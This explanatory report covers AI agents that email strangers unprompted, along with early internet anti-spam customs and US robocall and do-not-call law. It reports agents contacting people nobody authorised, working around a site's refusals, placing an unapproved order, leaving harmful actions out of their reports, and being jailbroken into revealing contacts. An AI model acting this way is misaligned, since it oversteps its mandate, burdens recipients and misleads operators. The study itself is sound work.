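# Rules for AI agents that contact people who did not ask to hear from them

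## What happens when an AI agent contacts a stranger

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, such as searching the web, filling in a form or sending an email. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, chooses the steps, and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents now have their own email accounts, phone lines and web browsers, and some write to people who have no connection with the agent or whoever runs it. Such contact is unsolicited, meaning the recipient neither requested the message nor agreed to receive it.

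Legislators have regulated unsolicited messages by telephone and email for decades, but they wrote those laws assuming that a person or company had decided to contact someone. An AI agent may pick the recipient, find the address and write a message about the recipient's own work, and the message may go out before any person has read it.

### From a goal to a message

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an action that the model may request, such as opening a web page or sending an email. The surrounding software gives the model the goal and a list of tools. The model responds with a request, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. The loop runs until the model reports that it has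 finished or a limit on time or money stops it. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes the model's text as going straight into another program instead of staying in a window for the user to review.

It is easy to give an AI agent access to email. Gauvin and Falcão announced in *Cloudflare Email Service* that any agent could send mail through the internet company Cloudflare with a few lines of code or a one-sentence instruction from its user. Other agents open Gmail in a browser and click the buttons as a person would.

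An email sent on 25 December 2025 shows how an AI agent can choose a stranger, find their address and write to them. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several agents a computer and a Google account each and lets them run for hours a day. Their goal on Christmas Day was to do random acts of kindness. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, took this to mean thanking famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped to create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the steps from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which brings up the author's email. It typed the address, and its session ended. The next session picked up from the agent's notes and added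 a subject line, another typed the letter, and a last one clicked "Send" and checked that the count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. The note about the address and the note about the sent email are just under six minutes apart. Nobody at Sage had picked Pike or looked at the letter before it was sent, and he was furious to receive it.

### Who decided to write

In the simplest case, a person orders the message. For example, a tenant tells an agent to ask a particular landlord whether a flat allows pets. The agent writes and sends the message, but it was the tenant who decided to bother the landlord.

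Pike's email is an example of a different case, in which a person sets a goal and the agent decides that writing to somebody would help achieve it. In Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, a reporter heard from an agent called Gaskell about a technology event that seven agents were organising under three humans, and learned that Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other journalists. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a letter from a sender that said it was an agent with a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. It said its three rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and to claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. All the rules it listed concern deception, and none covers whether it may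 write to strangers.

An agent can also contact someone when its task does not call for it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as fetching a file from a website, and then made the job fail with a harmless error. They labelled contact with third parties "Unauthorized Outreach" if nobody had authorised it or the task did not clearly need it. In one run, the website kept refusing requests for a dataset. The agent tried archives and other ways around the refusal, came across the site owner's email address in a CV, and wrote to the owner to ask for the data. The email tool was simulated, so no real person received the message.

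In about 900 runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 with such errors, Jha and colleagues counted 192 instances of outreach of medium or high severity, including messages the agents only planned or attempted. More than half came from tasks where the missing page's address contained a researcher's name. The 406 successful runs without errors produced only one instance of harmful behaviour of any kind at medium severity and none at high severity. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that meet an obstacle than about agents in general. Across all models and all types of harmful behaviour, the agents left about half of it out of their final reports, so an operator may not learn that an agent has contacted a stranger.

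The line between the last two cases depends on how broad the goal is. "Do random acts of kindness" covers almost any letter, while "download this file" covers hardly any. The distinction still matters for rule-making. A person who orders a message can know the rule and obey it. When the agent picks the recipient, the rule has to apply to the goal and instructions the operator wrote beforehand. An operator who never imagined the agent would write to anyone won't have written instructions about it, so the restraint has to come from the model or its tools.

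### The parties and what each can control

The developer trains the model. A hosting platform provides accounts, email addresses and computing power to many operators' agents. The operator sets up and runs an agent, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts; often they are the same. The recipient is the stranger the agent contacts. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, describes a "many hands problem" in which responsibility is split between those who supply the model, those who build a system on it and those who use the system.

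A developer can shape its model's default behavior for every operator, but it does not set the agent's goals. Readers easily miss this. For example, the AI Village emails carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in the project.

A hosting platform can limit how much email agents send. AgentMail, a San Francisco company that sells inboxes for agents, allows each inbox ten outgoing emails a day until a human verifies it, according to The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026). The company also slows accounts that behave unusually and watches for bounced messages. But a cap per inbox limits total volume only if the number of inboxes is also limited, and at AgentMail a program can create an inbox with a single request. Some agents had found the service through web search and signed themselves up.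 Other agents don't need a hosting platform. The agent that wrote to Schneier reported that it had set up its own mail server.

The operator has the most control, since it chooses the agent's goal, its tools and how much of its work a person reviews. After the Christmas emails, Sage added a rule against unsolicited email to its agents' standing instructions. The humans in charge of the event that Gaskell advertised went further and removed another agent's email access after it placed a £1,426 catering order without approval. Removing a tool is more reliable than giving an instruction, which a model may misinterpret or stop following, but Willison pointed out that an agent with a web browser can still register for a free email account. The operator can also have the agent write drafts for a person to send, and Gauvin and Falcão offer software for this. A principal who is not also the operator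 can cancel the task, but may never see the messages sent on their behalf.

Recipients can delete, filter or answer a message, and can complain if they can find out whom to complain to. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science usually describes an agent in terms of two parties, the program and whoever gives it an objective, whereas the law of agency has always included a third, the outsider the agent deals with. The law protects outsiders because they would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the gains and disown the harm. In practice this protection is weak, and the person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave the agent its permissions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but rarely found any notice to those people, any identifier for the agent's action or any way to challenge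 it.

### Consent, disclosure and refusal

Any rule for messages from AI agents to strangers has to settle whether the agent may make contact at all. It can require the recipient's consent before any contact (opt-in) or allow contact until the recipient refuses (opt-out). Designers of software that sends its own users reminders and greetings have long faced a milder form of this problem. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) cites their usual test, that an interruption is justified only when its expected value exceeds the burden it imposes. The test is harder to apply between strangers, because the sender's side estimates the value while the recipient bears the burden.

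Rules on what an agent's message must reveal can require disclosure, identification or both. Disclosure means telling the recipient that the sender is a machine. Identification means telling the recipient, in a form that can be checked, which agent sent the message and who answers for it. A message may do the first without the second. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes receiving a letter in September 2026 from an agent on the platform iLands. Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the platform's agents were writing to inboxes around the world at the time. The letter was openly labelled as the work of an AI, but Kgomo still could not tell whether a person had used software to write it or the software had made the approach itself, nor who would take responsibility for an exchange.

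A working opt-out is harder to provide than it looks. A reply saying "please don't write again" reaches only one agent, and its operator may be running others. Even that agent will honour the request in later sessions only if something has stored it. Replying also carries privacy risks. The email to Pike included a notice that the project publishes all conversations with the agent by default, so an objection would have been published too. Gaskell first declined to tell the Semafor reporter which other journalists it had approached, but handed over their names and some of their emails when the reporter asked for its raw logs.

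### What a message costs the sender and the reader

A letter from a stranger used to be a rough guarantee that somebody had thought it worth the time to write. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator wants 10,000 personalised emails of 300 words each. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that Puter's *Claude API Pricing* puts at roughly 0.75 of an English word, so each email comes to about 400 tokens. If the model also reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and notes about each recipient, it reads 30 million tokens and writes 4 million in total. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. The reading therefore costs $3 and the writing $2. If every recipient spends one minute on the email, together they spend 167 hours, about four weeks of full-time work.

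| How the 10,000 emails come about | Cost to the sender | Cost per hour of recipients' time |
|---|---|---|
| A small model drafts them | $5 | $0.03 |
| A top model drafts them | $400 | $2.40 |
| An agent makes a full run for each | $1,800 to $23,800 | $11 to $143 |
| A person writes each in ten minutes | 1,667 hours of work | 10 hours of work |

The second row uses the prices given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 and $40 per million tokens. The third row matters because an agent that looks for its own recipients also has to search, read pages and click, as well as draft messages. Jha and colleagues paid on average between $0.18 and $2.38 per run, depending on the model, though many of their runs were long because the tasks had failed. At the upper end, the sender's cost is no longer trivial. An operator who already has a list of addresses would have costs much closer to those in the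 first row.

The estimate of reading time may be too high. A recipient who deletes an email after reading the subject line needs perhaps five seconds, which would reduce the total to 14 hours. That is still a lot of other people's time for five dollars. Bulk spam has always relied on this imbalance, but its senders had to give everyone much the same text, whereas a personal letter used to take longer to write than to read.

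### The case for letting agents write

Messages between strangers can also be useful. A reader points out an error in a textbook, or a patient with a rare disease writes to the one laboratory that studies it. Hardly any recipients agreed in advance to receive such letters, so a strict opt-in rule would forbid nearly all of them if it applied to people. Even the stray email in the dataset experiment contained a request that researchers often make of one another.

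Some people need help to write such letters. The DRCF expects agents to be particularly useful to people who struggle with forms and customer-service queues because of a disability or limited English. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue more broadly that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, for example in challenging an unfair charge. They propose that people should ordinarily be able to use an authorised agent to do anything they are entitled to do online. They defend this principle for access to websites and do not discuss letters to strangers, but it is a short step to letting an agent write to anyone its user may write to.

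Willison holds that a human must decide whether to take up a stranger's time. On that view the tenant's question to the landlord is acceptable and the thank-you letter to Pike is not, however kind its wording. This rule doesn't limit volume, though, since it allows one person to order ten thousand emails while forbidding an agent to send a single email on its own initiative. The delegation principle does limit volume. Pattison and colleagues base part of their case on an operator's ability to confine an agent to what its principal would be able and entitled to do, and nobody can write ten thousand personal letters in an afternoon. They also want agents to state their purpose and name the principal who authorised them.

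## Early internet customs against unsolicited messages, 1978 to 2003

The people who used and ran computer networks made the first rules about unsolicited email, years before any legislature did. They relied on etiquette, public anger and system administrators' power to disconnect offenders. They disagreed about whether a message was objectionable because of its purpose, its volume or simply the fact that it was sent to a stranger.

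### Gary Thuerk's mailing, 1978

In 1978, ARPANET, the US government network from which the internet grew, had several thousand users, who were listed in a printed directory. Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted to invite every ARPANET user on the west coast to two product presentations. He had someone type in the addresses from the directory, and an engineer sent the message from his account on 3 May. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses and put the rest in the body of the message, so they sent it again to the people they had missed. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message and the replies. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening Pandora's In-Box* says the message was intended for 600 people, while the Columbia Journalism Review's *And that's the way it was* gives 393 recipients.

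The Defense Communications Agency, which ran ARPANET, complained to Thuerk's boss. Major Raymond Czahor of the agency also had a notice sent to the recipients, calling the mailing a "flagrant violation" because the network was for official government business only. He added that the agency relied on the network's sponsors and a contact person at each site to enforce this policy.

Users gave other reasons for objecting to the DEC mailing. Jake Feinler, of the network's information centre, thought it unfair that companies with access could advertise to a select market while their competitors could not. She urged users to deal with the matter themselves or face official controls. Mark Crispin, at Stanford, called the mailing an abuse of the directory, but would not have minded a more technical message from DEC. Richard Stallman, who later founded the free software movement, had not received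 the mailing and at first saw little harm in it. He changed his mind when he saw the length of the address list at the top.

Templeton believes the reaction kept the problem from returning for many years. But the mailing also made money. Over the next three years, DEC sold more than 20 of the new systems at about $1 million each, and Thuerk gave the presentations much of the credit.

### The green card advertisement, 1994

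Usenet was a worldwide system of public discussion boards, called newsgroups, whose servers passed copies of each post to one another. In January 1994 someone posted a religious message headed "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon" to every newsgroup, according to a timeline by the Internet Society (2017). On 12 April Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers from Phoenix, Arizona, advertised their help with the US lottery for green cards (residence permits). They posted the advertisement to 6,000 newsgroups according to the Los Angeles Times, or at least 5,500 according to History of Information. Posting it took about 90 minutes.

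The lawyers also broke the convention of cross-posting. Considerate users who wanted to reach several groups listed them all on a single copy of the message, so that each reader saw it once. Canter and Siegel posted a separate copy to every group, so someone who followed ten groups saw the advertisement ten times.

More than 30,000 people protested, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article (1994). Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a user in Australia who sent 1,000 false enquiries a day and a 16-year-old who threatened to burn down the law firm. The mail computer at the lawyers' internet provider crashed repeatedly, and after three days the provider closed their account. December (1994) reported in *From the Nets* that a second provider, Netcom, also cut them off for breaking Usenet's codes of behaviour. The couple still intended to go on advertising. They claimed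 to have gained a thousand clients and $100,000 at almost no expense, though many people accused them of exaggerating.

According to Wired (1996), Usenet users' standard way of dealing with a spammer was to publish the person's real name, home address, telephone number and provider, then send the provider so many complaints that its computer stopped working. The method was of doubtful legality and hurt the provider's other customers. It works only if users can identify the sender.

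### What the written guidelines asked of senders

Newcomers could not be expected to know these conventions, so engineers wrote them down in Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which they also publish the internet's technical standards. *Netiquette Guidelines* (RFC 1855; Hambridge, 1995) was voluntary advice that organisations could adopt. Hambridge told users to end each message with their contact details and not to send people large amounts of unsolicited information. She also told them not to write for information to people whose names they had seen in RFCs or on mailing lists, a rule that covers even a single polite email with nothing to sell.

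Hambridge's advice on chat rooms is even more relevant to AI agents. She advised users not to assume that strangers wanted to talk to them, and not to set their software to greet people automatically. She also warned that users who advertised in every newsgroup would probably lose their connection.

Hambridge's main objection to unsolicited advertising in 1995 was economic. Sender and recipient each paid about half the cost of delivering an email, and many people paid for their connection by the minute. In *DON'T SPEW* (RFC 2635), Hambridge and Lunde (1999) wrote that the recipient paid most of the cost. They estimated that a paper mailing in the US cost the sender about $1 per addressee, and a bulk email about a hundredth of a cent, or 10,000 times less. A sender who pays $1 per addressee has a reason to choose people who may be interested, but with bulk email it is cheaper to write to everyone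 than to choose.

This objection applies regardless of what the message contains, and Hambridge and Lunde applied it to religious and political mailings. They suggested that senders consider whose resources they were using, whether the recipients had consented in advance, and what would happen if everybody did the same. The question about consent amounts to an opt-in rule.

They also rejected the usual excuses, such as using the recipient's real name, promising to write only once, and offering an easy way off the list. In tests they cited, people sent removal requests from new email accounts they had used for nothing else. In over 80% of cases, a flood of junk mail followed, usually from other senders. Honest senders would solve only part of the problem, because a removal request to one business doesn't stop the next one from writing. AI agents raise the same problem. If a thousand operators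 may each write once, a recipient can get a thousand emails without anyone ignoring a refusal.

Part of the cost argument is weaker now because few people still pay by the minute to read their email. The remaining burden on readers is mostly the time it takes.

### Counting copies with the Breidbart Index

Usenet administrators wanted a limit that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a message. Seth Breidbart supplied a formula, which Lewis (1998), in *Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines*, sets out. If someone posts a message in *k* copies, and the copies go to *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ newsgroups, the Breidbart Index (BI) is

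BI = √*n*₁ + √*n*₂ + … + √*n*ₖ

Volunteers could cancel the posts once the index reached 20 within 45 days. If someone posted nine copies of a message to nine different groups each, the index was 9 × √9 = 27, so volunteers could cancel all nine. A single copy posted to 81 groups scored only √81 = 9 and stayed up. Both messages reached 81 groups, but the square root gave a lower score to cross-posting, which puts less load on the network and on readers. A single copy would have had to go to 400 groups to reach the threshold, more than Usenet's software allowed. On the lower estimate of 5,500 separate copies, the green card advertisement scores 5,500, which is 275 times the limit.

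To cancel a post, a volunteer or a program called a cancelbot sent a message instructing servers to delete it. Each server's administrator could ignore these messages, so the threshold of 20 applied only where administrators accepted it. Lewis stressed that a post's content did not matter, even if it supported a good cause. According to the Jargon File's entry *Breidbart Index*, volunteers would often reset the count for someone who convinced them that the posting was an accident. They could also add up posts by different people. The pyramid scheme "Make Money Fast" had passed 20 long before, so they could cancel any new copy immediately.

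Spam kept growing despite the counting. Hambridge and Lunde reported that by 1999 the cancellations produced as much traffic as the spam, and administrators were turning to filters.

### Robots.txt and blocklists

By 1994, programs called crawlers or robots were fetching web pages automatically, and some overloaded the sites they visited. That year the engineer Martijn Koster proposed that site owners place a text file called robots.txt at the top level of their sites, listing the parts that crawlers should not fetch. The rules can apply to one named crawler or to all crawlers. A crawler that follows the scheme reads the file first and skips the listed parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, made the scheme a formal standard in 2022 as RFC 9309, but compliance is still voluntary, and the file does not block crawlers that ignore it. A later section covers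 how present-day agents treat it.

A robots.txt file sets out which pages robots may read, but it cannot forbid contacting the people named on them. This gap mattered early on because spammers used robots to collect email addresses. The Los Angeles Times reported that the US Federal Trade Commission once hid an address on its home page, used it nowhere else, and received 5,150 spam messages there in seven months.

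Blocklists need no cooperation from the sender. The *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ* (1996) had an entry on whether a blacklist of abusers existed. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie started the Realtime Blackhole List. When a computer tried to deliver mail, the receiving server could automatically look up that computer's numerical internet address in the list and refuse the mail if the address was there. The anti-spam group Spamhaus also keeps a register of the people behind spam. In 2003 the register listed only operations that internet providers had expelled at least three times.

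Blocklists put pressure on providers too, since other networks may refuse mail from all of a provider's customers if it tolerates a spammer. The main objection to blocklists is that they can cut off all these customers because of one spammer. Hambridge and Lunde advised administrators to think carefully before blocking a whole site, and warned that filters would sometimes stop legitimate mail.

### Two court cases on email as trespass

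When blocking failed, some companies sued for trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property. Unlike trespass on land, it requires proof of actual harm.

The online service CompuServe sued Cyber Promotions, which sent advertisements to hundreds of thousands of internet users. CompuServe had told the company to stop and installed filters, but Cyber Promotions falsified the origin of its messages to get past them. CompuServe received about 9,970 complaints about junk email in November 1996, up from about 200 the year before.

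In *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (1997), Judge James Graham granted a preliminary injunction against Cyber Promotions' unsolicited emails to CompuServe subscribers. He accepted that a service like CompuServe at least tacitly invites everyone on the internet to write to its subscribers. But he found sufficient harm, even though the computers were undamaged, because the emails took up storage and processing power that CompuServe needed for its subscribers and had driven some of them away. He added that owners should try reasonable technical defences before they sue.

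The second case set the limit. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent Intel's employees six mass emails over 21 months criticising how the company treated its staff, each to thousands of addresses, perhaps as many as 35,000. He removed anyone who asked, but kept writing after Intel told him to stop, and switched computers to avoid its blocks. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected Intel's claim, by four votes to three according to Holland & Knight's *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003). The emails had neither damaged nor slowed Intel's computers, and the majority held that the time employees spent reading them was no more an injury to the computers than distress at an unpleasant letter is an injury to the mailbox.

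The judges left internet providers free to sue bulk mailers who overburden their equipment, and individuals could still bring other claims, such as defamation. But the ruling leaves little room for a trespass claim over an AI agent's email to a stranger. One email places almost no load on a mail server, and although it takes up the reader's attention, Intel could not recover for that kind of loss. Two federal courts had found that robots collecting data from websites were trespassing, partly because of the harm that would follow if others ran similar robots. That reasoning would fit AI agents better, since many operators may each send a few messages that add up to a large volume.

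### Why the customs held, and why they failed

In 1978 the network's managers knew who Thuerk was and could telephone his boss, and his employer needed its connection to the network. These conditions did more to enforce the rule than its wording did, and they depended on a small community in which most people were colleagues.

By 1994 no single authority controlled access to the internet. Canter and Siegel lost two providers, but others were willing to sell accounts, and later senders hid behind forged addresses. Senders could also tolerate being hated if enough people bought what they advertised. Most users still followed the customs, but a few senders could fill everyone's inbox. In 2003, campaigners believed that perhaps 150 people sent most of the spam, and the worst of it.

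Filtering gave spammers a reason to send more. The Los Angeles Times gives the example of a spammer who must send 100,000 emails to get one reply. If filters stop 90,000 of them, the spammer must send a million to get the same result. By May 2003, America Online, then the largest internet provider, was receiving more than 2.5 billion spam messages a day, well over 80% of its incoming mail. Later that year, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, the main US law on commercial email.

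Public anger can still influence an operator with a reputation to protect. Sage changed its agents' instructions after complaints about its Christmas emails, much as DEC stopped sending unsolicited messages after 1978. Public anger is unlikely to affect an operator whom nobody can identify.

### When every message is different

The Breidbart Index works only if someone can recognise copies of the same message. Lewis's definition covered posts that were "substantively identical", including those with small changes for each newsgroup and those advertising the same service. By that definition, ten thousand sales emails for one product would count together even if a language model worded each one differently.

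Letters with no common product are harder to classify. An agent might write to 100 programmers to thank each for a different piece of work. If each inbox counts as one newsgroup, the index is 100, five times the limit, when the letters count as copies, but only 1 per letter when they count as separate messages. The burden on the recipients is the same. When many agents on one platform write for purposes of their own, as on iLands, the messages may share neither a text nor an operator.

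Detection is harder too. Anyone could count posts on Usenet because the newsgroups were public, but the recipient of a personal email cannot see the other 99 messages. Only the sender's side or a company that hosts many inboxes can count them.

A better measure for such mail would be the number of strangers that one operator's agents contact in a given period. Like the index, it would apply regardless of content, but it would not rely on the messages having similar text. However, it requires knowing which agents belong to which operator.

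Hambridge's rule against writing to people whose names one has found on a list applies from the first email. Taken literally, it would also forbid useful letters, such as the patient's to the rare-disease laboratory. But her reason, that most people had no time to answer general questions about the internet, was narrower than her wording. A question that only the recipient can answer is a better reason to write, and an agent that can search the web has little excuse for sending a question that a search would answer.

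## Telephone law on machine calls and do-not-call lists, 1991 to 2026

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, passed twelve years before Congress passed a law on email, is still the main US statute on calls made by machines. Callers who use a machine generally need the recipient's consent first (opt-in), while salespeople who dial by hand may call strangers until they object (opt-out). Since 2003, people have been able to object to all such salespeople at once by adding their number to a national do-not-call list.

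### Consent, identification and damages under the 1991 Act

US regulators use the term "robocall" for any call made with an autodialler or with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and they count autodialled texts too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), every robocall to a mobile phone requires the recipient's prior express consent except in an emergency. Spoken consent is enough for an informational call, such as notice of a delayed flight, but an advertisement requires written consent. The rules for home landlines are looser, and business landlines have little protection.

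The Act therefore regulates the means of calling more than the message. A person can dial only so many numbers in a day, and a machine can dial far more. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules under the Act, ruled in 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial.

A recorded message must state at the start who is responsible for the call and also give that person's or company's telephone number or address. Someone who receives a single call has little way to check the name.

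Recipients can enforce the consent rule themselves by suing for $500 per call, or for their actual loss if it is greater. A court may triple the award to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. Recipients don't have to show that the call cost them money, whereas Intel lost its case over mass emails because it could not prove harm to its computers. If the recipients of 10,000 unlawful texts sue together, the sender risks paying between $5 million and $15 million.

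### How the Do Not Call Registry works

From 1992 the FCC required each telemarketer to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call. People had to repeat the request to every company, usually after the company had called them. The National Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened in June 2003, lets them refuse all telemarketers in advance. Registration is free. Telemarketers download the registered numbers for the areas they call and must remove them from their calling lists at least every 31 days.

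The Registry covers every advertising call to a listed number, including those dialled by hand. The FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* amended the commission's rules to state that the protection extends to texts. A company may still call people who have agreed in writing, bought something from it in the past 18 months or made an enquiry in the past three months. Someone on the list can sue after a second unlawful call from the same company within a year, but the company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures for avoiding such calls.

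Charities, pollsters and political campaigns may ignore the Registry because they are not selling anything. Telemarketers argued that this exemption made the list an unconstitutional restriction on their speech, and a trial judge in Colorado agreed in September 2003. A federal appeals court reversed his decision the next year, in *Mainstream Marketing Services v. FTC*. The court accepted that the government had a substantial interest in protecting privacy at home and in preventing fraud and abuse. The FTC had found commercial callers more likely than others to deceive people, and the older lists kept by each company had failed to stop the calls. The court held that the government could address part of a problem without addressing all of it.

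The judges gave particular weight to each household's freedom to decide whether to join. They called the Registry an opt-in scheme for that reason, though from the caller's side it is an opt-out. The ruling is a helpful precedent for a list of people who do not want to hear from AI agents, but only when the agents are selling something. Courts give non-commercial speech, such as the thank-you letter to Rob Pike, stronger protection.

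Political campaigns still need consent to robocall a mobile phone, because that rule depends on the machine used to make the call. The advocacy group Club for Growth has asked the FCC to drop the requirement, including for AI-generated voices. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), Rouzer argues in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) that dropping it would bring more unwanted calls and deepfakes of recognisable voices. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the FCC was still considering the petition in early October.

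### Evidence on whether the Registry reduced calls

People had registered more than 50 million numbers with the Registry by the time the rules took effect in October 2003, and more than 250 million by 2024. In a Harris poll in early 2004, 92% of those who had signed up reported getting fewer telemarketing calls, and a quarter reported getting none. The poll relied on memory and had no comparison group, but such a large reported change within a few months is hard to explain without the Registry.

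Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png studied how do-not-call registrations affected people who had not registered (*Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, 2015). They compared registrations across areas and over time, and found that heavier early registration in an area was followed by more registration later. They attribute this to telemarketers turning to the remaining households, which then signed up too. Word of mouth could produce a similar pattern. If their explanation is right, an opt-out list protects its members partly by shifting calls to people who haven't heard of it.

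Later figures are harder to interpret. The FTC received about 5 million complaints about unwanted calls in 2021 and about 2 million in 2024, but the drop may be partly because people stopped bothering to complain. The Congressional Research Service puts robocalls in April 2026 at 4.2 billion, or about 13 for each person in the country. That total includes appointment reminders and other calls people had agreed to receive, so it does not measure how often callers ignore the Registry.

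### Why fraudulent callers did not comply

Legitimate telemarketers had good reasons to follow the rules. They could be identified and found, they had money that a court could take, and checking a list cost little compared with a lawsuit. They also lost little by not calling people who had signed up to refuse sales calls.

None of this applied to fraudsters, and internet calling made their work easier by letting anyone place large numbers of calls from anywhere in the world at very low cost and display a false number on the recipient's phone. About 90% of robocalls appear to start within the US, but according to research that the Congressional Research Service cites, a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, come from abroad.

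Fines have done little to change this. The FCC can impose fines but cannot sue to collect them, so it must refer unpaid ones to the Department of Justice. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. In 2024 the department obtained a $10 million penalty against a company that had helped place billions of illegal robocalls, then suspended payment because the company could not pay.

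Regulators have therefore turned to telephone companies. These companies must digitally sign calls on internet-based networks to show whether the displayed number is genuine, and must file their plans for stopping robocalls in an FCC database. Other networks block traffic from companies that are not in it. But bankers complained in November 2026 that a company expelled from the database can register again under a new name, according to Law360's *Banks Tells FCC Robocall Loopholes Must Be Closed*. The signing requirement also does not cover texts, the most common way impostors reached their victims in 2025. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams that year.

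The Registry thus worked on callers who could be identified and sued, as the early internet's customs had. It also made an unexpected sales call to a registered number more likely to be a scam, because honest companies had stopped calling those numbers.

### How the legal definitions aged

Under the 1991 Act, a machine counts as an autodialler if it can use "a random or sequential number generator" to store or produce phone numbers, and can dial them. Machines of that time could dial every number in an exchange, including those of hospitals and emergency services. Thirty years later, most mass texts went to particular people whose numbers were held in databases.

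In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court decided whether the 1991 definition of an autodialler covered equipment that automatically texts stored numbers. Noah Duguid kept receiving texts warning that someone had logged in to his Facebook account, though he had no account, and his attempts to stop them failed. Facebook's software had stored his number and texted it automatically, but had not generated it. The Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that an autodialler must use a random or sequential number generator either to store numbers or to produce them. It noted that Duguid's reading could have made every smartphone an autodialler.

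The decision removed the consent requirement from most texts that companies send to a list. An AI agent that finds a person's number on a website and sends a text fits the 1991 definition even less. If the same agent calls and speaks in a synthetic voice, the other half of the rule applies and the agent needs consent. The difference has little to do with how much either message disturbs the recipient.

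The FCC also tried to change what counts as consent. Websites that compare loans or insurance often ask visitors to tick a box agreeing to calls from "marketing partners", and the linked list may contain hundreds of companies. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2023), the FCC adopted a "one-to-one" rule in December 2023 requiring consumers to agree to calls from each seller separately. The FCC announced that the rule was due to take effect on 27 January 2025.

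A federal appeals court struck it down three days before that date, in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*. The judges held that the FCC could not add conditions to the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent", and that someone who clearly agrees to hear from several companies has consented to all of them. A person can therefore agree to calls from hundreds of companies by ticking one box, but normally has to refuse each company separately.

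In June 2025 the Supreme Court further reduced the FCC's influence in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unsolicited faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. The FCC had decided that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts had considered themselves bound by that reading. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a trial court must interpret the statute for itself while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

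Courts soon disagreed about whether people on the Registry could sue over texts. In July 2025 a federal court in Illinois held that they could not, because a text is not a "telephone call", while a court in Oregon held that they could. FCC rules for new technology now give callers and recipients less certainty than they used to, because a judge in a private lawsuit may read the 1991 law differently from the FCC.

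### Withdrawing consent by any reasonable means

The TCPA requires consent but does not explain how to withdraw it. In 2015 the FCC ruled that people could withdraw consent in any reasonable way that clearly expressed their wish, and that a caller could not limit them to a method it chose. For example, a customer could tell an employee on the phone or reply to a text in their own words.

The FCC made this a formal rule in 2024, in *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers to Stop Robocalls*, and gave callers at most ten business days to honor a request. Three methods would always count as reasonable: pressing a key or speaking to an automated system during a call, replying to a text with "stop" or a similar standard word, and using a website or telephone number that the caller provides for such requests. If someone used another method and could show they had made the request, the caller would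 have to prove that the method was unreasonable.

The 2024 rule also contained a requirement that became known as "revoke all". If a person refused further contact in response to one message, the company would have to stop all robocalls to that person that required consent, whatever their subject. For example, a bank customer who replied "stop" to a payment reminder would also stop receiving appointment reminders by robocall.

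The "revoke all" requirement was due to take effect on 11 April 2025, but four days earlier the FCC postponed it by a year. Banks had argued that their separate business units could not yet pass refusals to one another. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), an order of 6 January, postponed it again to 31 January 2027. When it issued that order, the commission was considering whether to change the requirement, and electric utilities had warned that they might spend heavily on systems they would never need.

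### What companies and consumer groups wanted

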